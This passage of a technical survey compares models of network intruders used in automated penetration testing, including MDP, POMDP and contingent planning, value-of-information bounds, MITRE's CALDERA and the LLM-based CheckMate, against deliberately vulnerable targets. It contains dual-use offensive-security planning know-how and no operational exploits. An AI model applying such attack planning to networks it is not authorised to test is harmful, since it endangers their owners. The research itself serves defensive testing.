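The apply-once rule removes the absurd result but leaves some error. The MDP still overstates the attacker's chances by half, and its policy includes an attempt with B whose cost exceeds its expected reward. The POMDP attacker gets into fewer machines because it does not make an attempt that costs 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of success. An attacker who cared only about success would try both exploits, so the MDP's policy would be right for that attacker, although the model's prediction would still be too high.

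*Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* nevertheless chooses an MDP, on the grounds that POMDPs have not been shown to work on large networks and require someone to supply many probabilities. Hoffmann suggests a compromise in which the MDP keeps a little information about configurations. When an exploit fails, the model would also rule out other exploits that depend on the same property. In the example, this would stop the attacker from trying B after A fails. The rule would be too strict in the few cases where A failed for another reason. Hoffmann leaves open whether such a method's error could have a guaranteed limit.

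He arranges all these models in a grid. The rows show where the uncertainty is, and the columns show how freely actions can depend on one another.

| | Each action is one hop | Actions can need several gains, which are never lost | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No uncertainty** | Core Security's classical model | Many attack graphs | The malicious insider of Boddy and colleagues |
| **Uncertain outcomes** | Core Security's model with success probabilities | An MDP by Durkota and Lisý (2014) | General MDPs |
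| **Hidden state** | Core Security's model with hidden configurations | No published model in 2015 | The 2012 model of Sarraute and colleagues |

The 2012 model is in the last column because some of its exploits can crash the target, after which the attacker can no longer attack it. Hoffmann is mainly interested in the cells between the extremes, which are more realistic than classical planning and may be easier to solve than a general POMDP. The hop-by-hop models with uncertainty, for instance, resemble the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller discovers only on the way which roads are blocked. For all cells in the grid, even those with the most uncertainty, he recommends assuming that the attacker knows the network graph, because probabilities over possible graphs would be too hard to specify and to compute with.

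### How far do later solvers reach?

Simpler models have sometimes been hard to solve too. According to *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019), a solver that Durkota and colleagues had optimised for attack MDPs often ran out of memory, and work on both MDPs and POMDPs had remained mainly theoretical.

Shmaryahu and colleagues used small samples from a real network to measure how quickly POMDPs become harder to solve. The solver needed less than a second for two machines with 203 states, but 56 minutes for three machines with 8,323 states. It could not solve another three-machine problem with 20,213 states. The number of machines is a poor guide to difficulty because one more program or vulnerability can more than double the number of states.

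Two years later, Schwartz and colleagues ran the SARSOP solver on a single-machine problem with 3,072 states and a version with 30,720, allowing up to an hour for each. They wanted to include a defender, which earlier POMDP models of attackers had left out. They represented the defender by one number, the probability that a fact about the network changes at any given step, so what the attacker has learnt gradually goes out of date. The larger version has ten times as many states because the attacker must also work out how fast this happens.

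In their simulations, an attacker that allowed for such changes did much better than an ordinary POMDP attacker against a defender that altered settings at random, and about as well when there was no defender. But if it expected changes at more than about half of all steps, it wasted much of its time repeating actions. The apply-once rule assumes that configurations stay the same during the attack, so it would be a mistake in this setting, where an exploit that failed earlier may work after the defender has changed something.

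Schwartz and colleagues expect online solvers to scale better, because these plan during the attack and only for the beliefs that arise, but left them for future work. Ghanem and Chen's system IAPTS, which *HARMer* (2020) lists among automated attack planners, also passes its POMDP to an external solver. In the experiments described here, solvers that treated the network as one POMDP handled at most seven machines, even with a single program on each. The 2012 work reached 100 machines only by using the decomposition.

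Recent work mostly uses the POMDP to define the problem, and trains agents by trial and error (reinforcement learning) instead of solving the POMDP directly. *NASimJax* (2026) defines its simulated attacks as POMDPs and notes that an agent can act on its whole history of observations instead of an explicit belief, since the two are equivalent. The agent in *EPPTA* estimates the current state with a component modelled on the belief-update formula. Simon and colleagues compared several ways of giving agents access to their past observations, and found that this access greatly helps attackers in partially observable networks.

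## Can partial knowledge be modelled without probabilities?

A POMDP needs a probability for every configuration and a reward for every machine the attacker might want, and nobody has found a dependable way to obtain either. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed a model that uses neither. The attacker starts with a list of possible configurations and a choice of target machines. The team, which included Hoffmann, revised the model a year later in *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*. They wanted a model between classical planning, which can handle large networks but assumes the attacker knows the whole network, and POMDPs, which can handle only a few machines at once.

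### A plan that branches

The POMDP attacker in the previous section rules out every configuration that contradicts what it has seen, then scales up the probabilities of the rest. In contingent planning, the attacker rules out configurations in the same way but assigns no probabilities. If a port scan leaves six of eight configurations possible, the attacker knows that one of the six is true but not which is most likely.

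A contingent planning problem has five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the actions that change something, the sensing actions, a formula that describes the possible starting states, and the goal. The formula can link machines, for instance by stating that exactly one of the office's two desktops runs a certain program. An attacker who does not find the program on the reception desktop then knows that it is on the bookkeeping desktop. The POMDP decomposition in the previous section solves each machine separately, so it cannot use such a link.

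If b is the set of states the attacker thinks possible, an exploit a turns it into

b′ = { a(s) : s ∈ b },

where a(s) is the state that results from using a in state s. A sensing action that tests a fact p leaves the states alone and splits the set in two:

b₁ = { s ∈ b : p is true in s } and b₀ = { s ∈ b : p is false in s }.

In PDDL, a sensing action has an observation where an exploit has an effect:

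```
(:action probe-system
  :parameters   (?source ?target - host ?x - system)
  :precondition (and (controlled ?source)
                     (connected ?source ?target))
  :observe      (has-system ?target ?x))
```

The attacker can probe for operating systems and programs but can't find out by probing whether a vulnerability is present, because a patch may be invisible from outside. An exploit gains control only if the vulnerability exists. The attacker doesn't see the result directly and has to check for control in a separate step.

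Suppose the bookkeeping desktop runs either the older or the newer operating system, and somebody may or may not have patched it. That makes four possible states. Exploit A works on the older system and exploit B on the newer one, but neither works after the patch. The plan is a tree:

- Probe the desktop for the older system.
  - If it is there, two states remain. Use exploit A and check for control.
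    - If the attacker has control, go on to the file server.
    - If not, the desktop must be older and patched. Stop.
  - If it is not there, the desktop runs the newer system. Use exploit B and check for control.
    - If the attacker has control, go on to the file server.
    - If not, the desktop must be newer and patched. Stop.

Each true state of the desktop leads down exactly one branch.

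The attacker may take an action only if its preconditions hold in every state of the belief. Shani (2024), in *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, uses the same rule and explains that it limits how many actions a planner must consider at each step. In the attack model, the operating system is a precondition of the exploit, so the attacker has to probe before attacking. This rules out the bolder policy from the start of the report, trying exploit A at once, which took 3.3 actions on average. The only policy left is the cautious one, which takes four actions, so not knowing the operating system adds one action instead of 0.3. (These figures leave out the checks for control.) A modeller could avoid this by making the operating system a condition of the exploit's success instead of a precondition for trying it.

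Trees also grow quickly. A tree with 20 observations on every branch, each with two possible results, has 2²⁰ ends, more than a million. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) warns that complete plans can be "prohibitively large" and proposes planning during execution, when only one branch matters. Shmaryahu and colleagues keep the complete plan but merge branches that lead to the same belief, so the planner works out the rest of the attack only once.

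### When may the attacker give up?

In ordinary contingent planning, every branch must end at the goal, but two branches of the tree above end in failure. If the desktop may have the patch, no tree can reach the file server in every case, so a standard planner would report that no plan exists. This would be useless to a defender, who wants to know which attacks work on an unpatched desktop. Accepting any plan with at least one successful branch would not help either, because the planner could then treat every exploit as successful, as a classical planner does.

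A POMDP has an action for giving up, but its proper cost is unclear in a model without rewards. If it costs the same as any other action, the best plan is always to give up immediately. If it costs much more, the planner has to examine every plan that avoids giving up before it can consider one that gives up, as Shmaryahu and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Someone would also have to choose the cost, and the model was meant to make such choices unnecessary.

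Shmaryahu and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker give up only when no sequence of exploits could reach a target in any state still in the belief. The plan therefore succeeds in every configuration where success is possible. They call this a "maximally successful attack".

The rule is sound because exploits in this model never change a configuration. If a configuration has a route of working exploits from the internet to the target, those exploits keep working whatever the attacker does, and the attacker never loses a machine already gained, so the target stays within reach. If there is no such route at the start, no action can create one. A state is therefore hopeless later in the attack only if its configuration was hopeless from the beginning, and an attacker who gives up under the rule has not missed a chance to reach the target.

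If attacks could do damage, the give-up rule would accept bad plans. Suppose an exploit can crash the office's web server, which is the only way in from the internet. The planner could crash the server, prove that the file server is now out of reach and stop. This plan would count as valid even though the attacker never reached the file server. In the POMDP model of Sarraute and colleagues, a minority of exploits can crash the target when they fail, so the rule would not work there unchanged. Schwartz and colleagues criticise the contingent model for assuming that configurations stay the same, that attackers never lose what they have gained and that there is no defender. The give-up rule depends on all three assumptions. If an administrator can patch a machine or restore an old program during the attack, a goal that was reachable can become unreachable, or the reverse. The same problem arises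 outside security. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) starts from a similar definition of contingent planning but warns that lunar work does have dead ends, since a rover cannot restore a damaged connector.

The rule also makes the attacker very persistent. In the POMDP example with two exploits and a hidden protection, the failure of exploit A reduced the chance that B would work from 20 to 5 per cent, and the attacker gave up. A contingent attacker knows only that B might still work, so it has to try B, even if the chance is one in a million. On the 100 machines in that example, it would break into 24 instead of 20, but its average reward would be +6 instead of +10. A defender who wants to find everything that a determined intruder could reach may prefer this attacker, but it is a poorer guide to what an intruder with limited time would try.

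Without probabilities, the choice of which configurations to list as possible also matters more. A configuration that almost never occurs gets its own branches in the plan, just like the most common one. If the true configuration isn't listed, the plan may have no suitable branch for it.

### Planning as if every unknown route were open

The abstract version of the model is a map of arrows between machines. Each arrow stands for an exploit the attacker could try from one machine against another, and its label lists what the exploit requires of the target. The arrow is open if the target's configuration meets those requirements and blocked otherwise. The attacker knows the arrows and their labels but not which arrows are open. This resembles the Canadian Traveller Problem, except that an attacker who finds a route blocked doesn't have to backtrack, because it still controls every machine it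 has taken.

For one known configuration, a program can easily test whether an attack exists by deleting the blocked arrows and looking for a route to the target. It cannot do this separately for each configuration in a huge belief. The solver therefore treats every arrow as open until it learns otherwise, and works as follows:

1. It finds the shortest route from a controlled machine to a target with Dijkstra's algorithm and selects the first machine on that route.
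2. It probes that machine for the operating system or program that the largest number of its possible vulnerabilities require.
3. If a vulnerability matches what the probes have found, it tries the exploit. Otherwise it probes for something else.
4. Once it controls the machine, it computes the shortest route again.
5. If every exploit against the machine has failed, it checks whether a target could still be within reach. If so, it continues by another route, and if not, it gives up.

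In the office, suppose the attacker controls the web server and both desktops can reach the file server. The two routes have the same number of steps, so the solver might start with reception. If every exploit against reception fails, the solver tries bookkeeping. If those exploits also fail, blocked arrows cut the web server off from the file server, and the attacker can stop without knowing anything about the file server's configuration.

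The solver may take some time to detect a hopeless position because it checks only whether blocked arrows cut off the targets. But the attacker eventually runs out of exploits to try, so every branch ends.

The method is quick because it leaves out much of the detail. It counts steps rather than minutes, so it cannot distinguish the 25-minute route through bookkeeping from the 30-minute route through reception. It also ranks a short route through a well-maintained machine above a longer one through neglected machines, because it has no information about which exploits are likely to work.

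### Two real networks and six tiny ones

Shmaryahu and colleagues used scans of two real organisations, and report that earlier planning research had tested its methods only on artificial networks. A vulnerability scanner detects only what is visible from the machine it runs on, so for the network they describe in detail, they ran it once in every subnetwork and once from outside. They kept only serious vulnerabilities and removed every machine without one, which left 35 hosts in the first network. The goal there was to control either of two randomly chosen machines in the innermost subnetwork.

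The scans revealed each machine's operating system and programs, so the team had to add uncertainty to the attacker's knowledge. In the 2018 version, as far as the attacker knew, each machine could have any operating system found in its subnetwork, and its list of possible programs included some that ran on neighbouring machines. The attacker also did not know whether a vulnerability reported by the scanner existed. The attacker's list of possible configurations always included the operating system and programs the scanner had found, an advantage a real intruder might not have.

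The planner took 116 seconds to find a plan for the first network and 3,270 seconds (about 55 minutes) for the second, which had 95 hosts. A POMDP of the first network would have had about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states. The plan sizes are less certain. The 2018 paper gives 1,435 actions for the first plan, whereas the 2017 version gives 1,453. For the second plan, the 2018 paper gives 3,270 as both the number of seconds and the number of actions, which may be a copying error.

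The 2017 paper also describes a shortcut that makes the first result less impressive. When the planner probed a machine for its operating system, it followed only the branch that matched the real machine. If the machine ran Windows 7, for instance, the planner didn't work out what the attacker would do after finding Windows NT. As a result, the plan branched only on whether exploits succeeded. Shmaryahu and colleagues justify this as a better simulation of an attack on that particular network. But an attacker who didn't know the operating system would need a plan for either answer, which would take longer to compute. The 2018 paper reports the same 116 seconds and does not mention the shortcut.

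The team measured plan quality on six sampled networks of two or three machines, small enough to attempt with a POMDP solver. The table shows each method's expected reward, the percentage by which the contingent plan fell short, and the computing time.

| Machines | POMDP states | POMDP reward | Contingent reward | Shortfall | POMDP time (s) | Contingent time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 203 | 291 | 256 | 12% | 0.75 | 0.009 |
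| 2 | 493 | 266 | 247 | 7% | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 125 | 393 | 316 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4,913 | 270 | 245 | 9% | 587 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8,323 | 139 | 115 | 18% | 3,349 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 20,213 | Not solved | 104 | Unknown | Not solved | 0.3 |

The contingent planner lost between 7 and 20 per cent of the reward, but it was more than 17,000 times as fast in the largest case that both could solve. A version that chose at random earned 60 on the first network and between −14 and 7 on the others, so most of the contingent planner's reward came from its rule for choosing actions. The team attributes part of the shortfall to this rule ignoring costs and probabilities. Shani has since put probabilities back into contingent planning, with a method that estimates the cost of a whole plan, including the sensing it will need. In tests, this method reduced the number of simulated runs the solver needed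 by a factor of ten.

The rewards in the comparison probably favoured the contingent planner. An attacker earned 1,000 for controlling a target and nothing for giving up in a hopeless position, but lost 1,000 for giving up while an attack was still possible. This penalty pushes the POMDP attacker to persist, as the give-up rule forces the contingent attacker to do. The gap might have been wider if the POMDP attacker could have given up early without a penalty, as in the example with the hidden protection. There is also no evidence about how the gap changes on larger networks, where the POMDP solver cannot provide a comparison.

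The experiments show that a planner can account for some hidden configurations on a network of realistic size. Neither paper runs a classical planner on the same networks, so the results don't show how much the hidden configurations matter. They also don't test the team's view that classical planning makes the attacker look too strong, though that view may well be right.

### The attacker still has the network graph

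Both the contingent model and the main POMDP model hide the configurations but give the attacker the complete network graph. Readers can easily miss this in papers that present their attackers as having incomplete knowledge. Before they start, the attackers in these models know that two desktops are behind the web server and that one of them can reach the file server, which an outsider who had just broken into the web server would not know.

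Shmaryahu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network graph. They write that this assumption "can be easily removed" by adding sensing actions that reveal which machines a controlled machine can reach. They keep it because an attacker with no knowledge of the graph must advance blindly, which "makes it difficult to create smart attacks".

If their solver treated every unknown connection as open, the shortest route would always lead straight to the target, so it would no longer indicate which machine to attack first. The attacker would also find it much harder to prove a position hopeless, since an undiscovered machine might offer another route. The number of possible graphs is a smaller obstacle. A network of 35 machines has 35 × 34 = 1,190 possible one-way connections and therefore 2¹¹⁹⁰ possible graphs, far fewer than the 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states of the first network's POMDP.

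Other researchers give different reasons for revealing the graph. Sarraute and colleagues call it "safe to assume" that a testing tool knows the network's structure, because the structure rarely changes and changes are easy to record. Hoffmann recommends the assumption to keep the models manageable, but concedes that it is unrealistic for an outside attacker. These are good reasons for a company that tests its own network, or for a researcher who needs a problem that a computer can solve, but they don't show that real intruders know the graph.

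Even the graph that the attacker receives may contain errors. The 2017 version connects two machines in both directions if either can reach the other, so the graph can include a route that a firewall would block.

Adding sensing actions for connections would still leave out some discoveries. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, argue that real intruders face "unbounded uncertainty" because they often cannot list the possible results of an action before taking it. For example, an intruder who searches a machine for stored passwords may find accounts they had never heard of, and nobody can write a plan branch for such an account in advance.

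## How much is full knowledge worth in theory?

A short proof partly supports Shmaryahu and colleagues, who hold that complete knowledge makes an attacker look too strong. If an attacker always makes the best use of what it knows, learning the true state of the network never lowers its expected reward. Let V(s) be the highest expected reward for an attacker who knows that the state is s, and V(b₀) the highest for an attacker who has only the initial belief b₀. Then

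Σₛ b₀(s) V(s) ≥ V(b₀).

An attacker who learns the state can ignore it and follow the best uninformed policy, which earns V(b₀) on average. In each state, the best policy for that state earns at least as much as the uninformed policy, so the average on the left is at least V(b₀).

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) lists the left side as a quick upper bound on the value of a POMDP, because a planner can compute it by treating the state as visible. The difference between the two sides is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most expected reward an ideal attacker should give up to learn the state. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) proves that partial information cannot be worth more than this. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the use of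 such values in decision-making to Howard's 1966 work.

*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) turned the inequality into a general method for problems that involve a long series of decisions under uncertainty. The method lets the decision-maker see information early, which often replaces one hard problem with many easy ones. For a network, a researcher could draw configurations at random from b₀, find the best attack on each one with a classical planner, and average the rewards. An attacker who doesn't know the configuration could not earn more than that on average.

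### Two desktops and one weakness

Suppose exactly one of the office's two desktops has a weakness the intruder can exploit. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is the reception desktop and a 40 per cent chance that it is the bookkeeping desktop. The intruder gains 100 for controlling the vulnerable desktop, and loses 30 for each attempt and 10 for each scan. Scans are always right, so scanning reception is enough to identify the vulnerable desktop, because if reception is not vulnerable, bookkeeping must be.

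| Attacker | What it does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which desktop is vulnerable | Attacks that desktop | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Best uninformed attacker | Scans reception, then attacks the vulnerable desktop | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 |
| Never scans | Attacks reception, then bookkeeping if that fails | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 |
| Ignores every result | Attacks both desktops regardless | 100 − 60 = 40 |
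| Plans only for the likelier case | Attacks reception and stops if that fails | 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 |

The expected value of perfect information is 70 − 60 = 10, which is the cost of the scan. If scans cost nothing, the information would be worth nothing to an ideal attacker. If a scan cost more than 12, the best uninformed attacker would skip it and attack reception first. The information would then be worth 12, because a wrong first guess wastes 30 and happens 40 per cent of the time. The value of control makes no difference here, because the uninformed attacker finds the weakness anyway. Even if control were worth 1,000, the information would still be worth 10.

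The attacker in the last row behaves like Core Security's planner, which treats the most plausible configuration as certain. Its model predicts a reward of 70, but it earns 30 on average. Only 10 of this overestimate of 40 comes from the missing information. Another 2 comes from failing to scan (the difference between 60 and 58), and the remaining 28 comes from having no next step when the first attempt fails. The overestimate also grows with the value of control. If control were worth 1,000, the model would predict 970 and the attacker would earn 570.

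A model that plans for the most likely case can also be too pessimistic. In the earlier example with 100 machines and a hidden protection, a classical planner would find no attack and predict a reward of 0, although the best uninformed attacker earns an average of 10 per machine. An attacker who knew every configuration would attack only the 24 vulnerable machines and earn 0.24 × 90 = 21.6 per machine, averaged over all 100. Full knowledge is therefore worth 11.6 per machine, of which 8 comes from avoiding failed attempts and only 3.6 from breaking into four more machines.

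Laouar and colleagues use "value of information" differently, to mean the difference in value between reacting to observations and ignoring them. For the two desktops this is 60 − 40 = 20, twice the value of knowing the answer at the start. They want to save computing time by ignoring observations where they matter little. A planner that looks ten steps ahead, with ten possible actions at each step and two possible results for each action, has 20¹⁰ histories to consider. Ignoring the results cuts this to 10¹⁰, about a thousand times fewer.

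The upper bound can be far above what an uninformed attacker can achieve, as in the protection example (21.6 versus 10). Brown and Smith (2022), in a review with the same title as the 2010 paper, call such bounds "often quite weak". They tighten the bounds by penalizing the decision-maker for using knowledge it should not have yet. The penalty must not reduce an uninformed decision-maker's average result.

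In the example with two desktops, suppose that attacking reception first brings a penalty of 12 if reception is vulnerable and a bonus of 18 if it is not. For an uninformed attacker, these cancel out on average, because 0.6 × 12 = 0.4 × 18. An informed attacker who attacks reception only when it is vulnerable always takes the penalty and earns 70 − 12 = 58. Attacking bookkeeping first works the same way, with a penalty of 18 and a bonus of 12, and earns the informed attacker 52. Attacking the wrong desktop first to collect the bonus earns no more. The informed attacker now does best by scanning, which has no penalty, and earns 60, the same as the best uninformed attacker. But setting these penalties and bonuses requires knowing the value of each first move, which researchers can only estimate in a large problem.

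### Why a real agent may not benefit

The proof assumes that the information is true and that the attacker can ignore it at no cost. Neither assumption is safe for a real agent. Suppose somebody tells the intruder which desktop is vulnerable, and the intruder trusts the tip completely, turning to the other desktop only after a failure. If the tip is right with probability q, the intruder earns

70q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 30q.

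This exceeds the 60 it could have earned by scanning only if the tip is right more than two-thirds of the time. An ideal attacker would know how reliable the tip was and would scan anyway if the tip was unreliable.

True but incomplete information can also mislead. The intruder might correctly learn that bookkeeping runs an older system, on which the weakness is more common, and attack it first even though the weakness is on reception. An ideal attacker gains from such clues on average but not every time. A real agent may also spend effort on irrelevant details, and if its time is limited, reading a long network diagram leaves less for the attack.

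Uninformed agents have weaknesses too, and these make information look more valuable. Many planners simulate possible futures and concentrate on the actions that seem most promising. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that such planners tend to neglect gathering information because it delays the reward. A scan looks useful only if the planner also simulates the right attack after it, which it may not do when planning time is short.

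Some planners assume that the state will soon become visible whatever the agent does. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to guess which of two equally likely states it is in. A correct guess earns 1, so the agent can expect 0.5 at best. It can also wait, which reveals nothing. A planner that assumes it will see the state after one step expects almost 1 from waiting, so it waits. It then faces the same choice with the same belief. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that such planners fall short whenever an informative action would raise the total expected reward, because they assign no value to the information.

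The information effect, the change in an agent's score when it is told something, therefore depends on both the network and how well the agent searches. All the uninformed attackers in the table would score 70 if they knew which desktop was vulnerable and planned for it. The effect would be 10 for the best of them, 12 for the one that never scans and 40 for the one that stops after a failure. An experimenter who measured 40 might conclude that the network was hard to explore, when the main problem was that the agent gave up too soon. An agent that uses information badly could show an effect below 10, or even below zero.

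### The effect of a budget

The rewards above combine success and cost in one number. The table instead uses fixed budgets, as Hoffmann proposes, and shows the best possible success rates for the two desktops.

| Budget | Informed | Uninformed, can scan | Uninformed, cannot scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 to 39 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 40 to 59 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 60 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

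A budget of 30 covers one attempt and no scan, so knowing in advance what the scan would reveal raises the intruder's success rate by 40 percentage points. A budget of 40 covers both, so the information no longer changes the success rate. It still saves the intruder 10, but a test that measures only success would not show this. Such a test would also show no effect with a budget under 30, because even an informed intruder fails.

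In larger networks the gap can be much wider. Suppose exactly one of n machines is vulnerable, all are equally likely, and the attacker cannot scan. With k attempts, an uninformed attacker succeeds with probability k/n, or 10 per cent for 5 attempts on 50 machines. An informed attacker needs one attempt. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the uninformed attacker always succeeds in the end, after an average of

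(1 + 2 + … + n) ÷ n = (n + 1) ÷ 2

attempts, which is 25.5 for 50 machines. The same information therefore raises the success rate by 90 percentage points with a limit of 5 attempts, and by nothing with a limit of 50.

An attacker who considers cost might not start searching. With the earlier prices and 50 machines, a first scan costs 10 and has a 2 per cent chance of finding a target worth 70. The chances improve as the attacker rules machines out, but not soon enough to recover the cost of the early scans. An attacker who doesn't know which machine is vulnerable therefore does best to leave the network alone and earn 0, so knowing is worth the full 70. Searching is worthwhile only if there are 13 machines or fewer.

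The effect of one fact also depends on what else the attacker knows, so a single figure for its worth makes sense only when that other knowledge is specified. If an attacker has one attempt to pick the right machine out of two and the right exploit out of two, and all four combinations are equally likely, its chance of success is 25 per cent. Knowing either the machine or the exploit raises this to 50 per cent, and knowing both raises it to 100 per cent. The first fact therefore adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 50, whichever comes first. Brown and Smith prove that additional information never lowers the best achievable value when there is no charge for it.

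### Blocked roads and failed exploits

Contingent planning doesn't use probabilities, so it can't give an expected value. One alternative is to divide the cost of an attack by what it would have cost an attacker who knew everything, and to take the worst case. Computer scientists call this the competitive ratio. They have studied it for the Canadian Traveller Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. In this problem, a driver has a complete road map and wants to reach a town by the shortest route. Up to k roads are blocked, though at least one route is open, and the driver discovers a blocked road only on reaching one end of it.

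Westphal proved that no fixed strategy can guarantee a competitive ratio below 2k + 1. Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs*, describe the map behind this result, which has k + 1 identical, separate routes. Suppose there are four 10-kilometre routes to a town, and snow blocks three of them just short of it. In the worst case, the driver tries the three blocked routes first, each 20 kilometres there and back, and then takes the open one. The driver travels 70 kilometres instead of 10, a ratio of 7, or 2 × 3 + 1. If each route is equally likely to be the open one, the average is 40 kilometres.

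A simple strategy matches the bound on every map. *Canadians Should Travel Randomly* describes a driver who goes back to the start after each blockage and takes the shortest route that might still be open. None of these routes is longer than the best open one, so k round trips and one final journey total at most 2k + 1 times the ideal distance.

The greedy strategy, which continues from each blockage by the shortest remaining route, can be far worse. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, note that on some maps its ratio grows exponentially with k. They also give an example on a square grid of streets, where the destination is three streets away and there is an open detour of five. The greedy driver turns the other way and follows a long row of blocked streets, hoping each time that the next one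 will be open. With 100 blocked streets, the journey is 201 streets long, about 40 times the ideal distance. Their own strategy for such grids has a ratio that grows only with the square root of k, so the extra distance caused by not knowing what is blocked depends heavily on the layout of the map.

Hoffmann calls the intruder's version the Canadian Hacker Problem. In the example with four routes, if each route costs 10 and three of them fail at the last exploit, the intruder's total is 4 × 10 = 40 instead of the driver's 70, because the intruder never has to travel back. In general, an intruder can guarantee a ratio of at most k + 1, where k is the number of exploits that fail, by always following the lowest-cost route that might be open from any machine it controls. Because it still controls its starting point, this route never costs more than the best open one. Each failed attempt rules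 out at least one of the k exploits, so the intruder follows at most k + 1 routes. This greedy strategy can perform very badly for a driver, but the bound limits how badly it can perform for an intruder. Shmaryahu and colleagues' solver does something close to this, leaving aside the cost of its probes.

The intruder has a disadvantage too, because it has to attempt an exploit to find out whether it works. A driver at a junction can see which of four roads to the town are blocked and take the open one, but an intruder with four possible exploits against the file server may have to try them all. Scans can reduce the number of attempts, and so can inference from failed ones, since a single patch may block several exploits.

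The ratio is also of limited use to a defender. It assumes that a route exists, but a real intruder may spend days on a network with no way in, which an informed attacker would never have tried to enter. In the models, both the driver and the intruder also start with a complete map, and the bounds cover only the effort of finding out which routes are open.

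## How do agents cope when the network itself is hidden?

All the planners described so far start with the network graph. An intruder that has just taken the office's web server without a map cannot plan an attack on the file server, because it doesn't know the file server exists. It must make assumptions about the part of the network it cannot see, act on them, observe the result and plan again. The contingent solver does this on a small scale when it treats every untested route as open. Other researchers have built planners that work this way on whole networks, or have trained agents on simulated networks.

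### Planning with placeholders

Miller and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built CALDERA, a program that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. They wanted defenders to be able to run it without entering any details of the network.

An ordinary planning problem has a fixed set P of facts that can be true or false. In the MITRE version, the intruder at time i knows of only some of these facts, Fᵢ ⊆ P, and may not know whether they are true. For instance, if the intruder finds Joe's account, it adds "Joe is an administrator" to Fᵢ as a possibility. POMDPs and contingent plans need all of P in advance, so Miller and colleagues look only for the best next action.

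CALDERA's planner works out which actions are possible, combines them into plans and gives each plan a score. It then carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again. The score of a plan with actions a₁, a₂, … is

S = R(a₁) ÷ 1 + R(a₂) ÷ 2 + R(a₃) ÷ 3 + …,

where R is the reward for each kind of action. Suppose that copying a secret file is worth 12 and every other action is worth 1. A plan that copies the file at its second step scores 1 + 12 ÷ 2 = 7. If it needs one more step to get there, it scores 1 + 1 ÷ 2 + 12 ÷ 3 = 5.5. The rewards take no account of the machine involved, so stealing passwords is worth the same on every desktop.

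To look several steps ahead, the planner has to assume something about what it hasn't seen. In early simulations, it generated a complete network consistent with the known facts and planned an attack on it. It repeated this with many different networks and chose the action that most often came out best. This worked better than a fixed sequence of actions or a planner that did not look ahead. But generating whole networks was slow, and the planner became less accurate the more it had to fill in. A later version guessed only a few missing facts, such as who administers a known machine, and did significantly better. Even that was too slow for CALDERA, which has to keep track of 15 kinds of object, each with many properties.

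The version in CALDERA uses a nameless placeholder for what an action will produce, instead of guessing. The action's description specifies what kind of thing the placeholder stands for. When planning a search for other machines, the planner assumes the search will find one new machine and considers what it could do next with that machine. It can therefore identify a search as useful because it may lead to an attack. But the placeholder contains no information about how likely the new machine is to have a weakness, so the planner cannot distinguish a promising search from a hopeless one.

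Miller and colleagues report that CALDERA fully compromised their laboratory networks with this method, though they ran no rigorous trials. The number of plans grows very quickly with their length. The planner works toward broad aims, such as copying every sensitive file it finds, and directing it at one particular machine takes a lot of manual adjustment.

### A language model and a planner

MITRE's programmers had to describe in advance what each action could find. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, leave part of this work to a language model. Their system, CheckMate, uses a classical planner to keep a list of known facts and work out which actions are possible. A language-model agent carries out the actions. Fixed rules turn output in a standard format into facts, and a language model converts the rest.

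The list of facts, S, at first contains only what the user supplies, such as the target's address. CheckMate then repeats four steps:

1. For every action in its library, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to it from S. If there is one, the planner puts the first action of the sequence on a shortlist.
2. The language model picks an action from the shortlist.
3. The agent carries it out.
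4. If the action's effects were known in advance, the planner adds them to S. If not, as with a scan, CheckMate translates the output into facts and adds those.

Suppose a scan finds that the office's web server runs a certain publishing program. CheckMate can now check the program's version and try exploits against it, because the program's presence is a precondition for these actions. The loop ends when CheckMate reaches the goal or has no actions left to try.

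CheckMate's planner cannot plan past a scan, because the scan's effects are unknown until it has run, whereas CALDERA's planner can do so by using placeholders. The language model therefore has to choose which scan is worth running. CheckMate also never removes a fact from S. If the model misreads a scan, the planner treats the mistake as certain, just as Core Security's planner does with a wrong guess about a configuration.

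Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Sonnet 4.5. The targets were 120 deliberately vulnerable applications from a public collection. CheckMate gained control of an ordinary user's session on 88 per cent of them, which the team reports as an improvement of more than 20 per cent over Claude Code's success rate. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. In tests with three attempts per target, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the targets.

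In one attack, CheckMate needed three steps, while Claude Code needed 26. CheckMate scanned every port (a numbered channel through which a program receives messages) at the start. Claude Code scanned the first 100, then 1,000, then a list of common ones, and only later found the port it needed. It also kept abandoning one line of attack for another.

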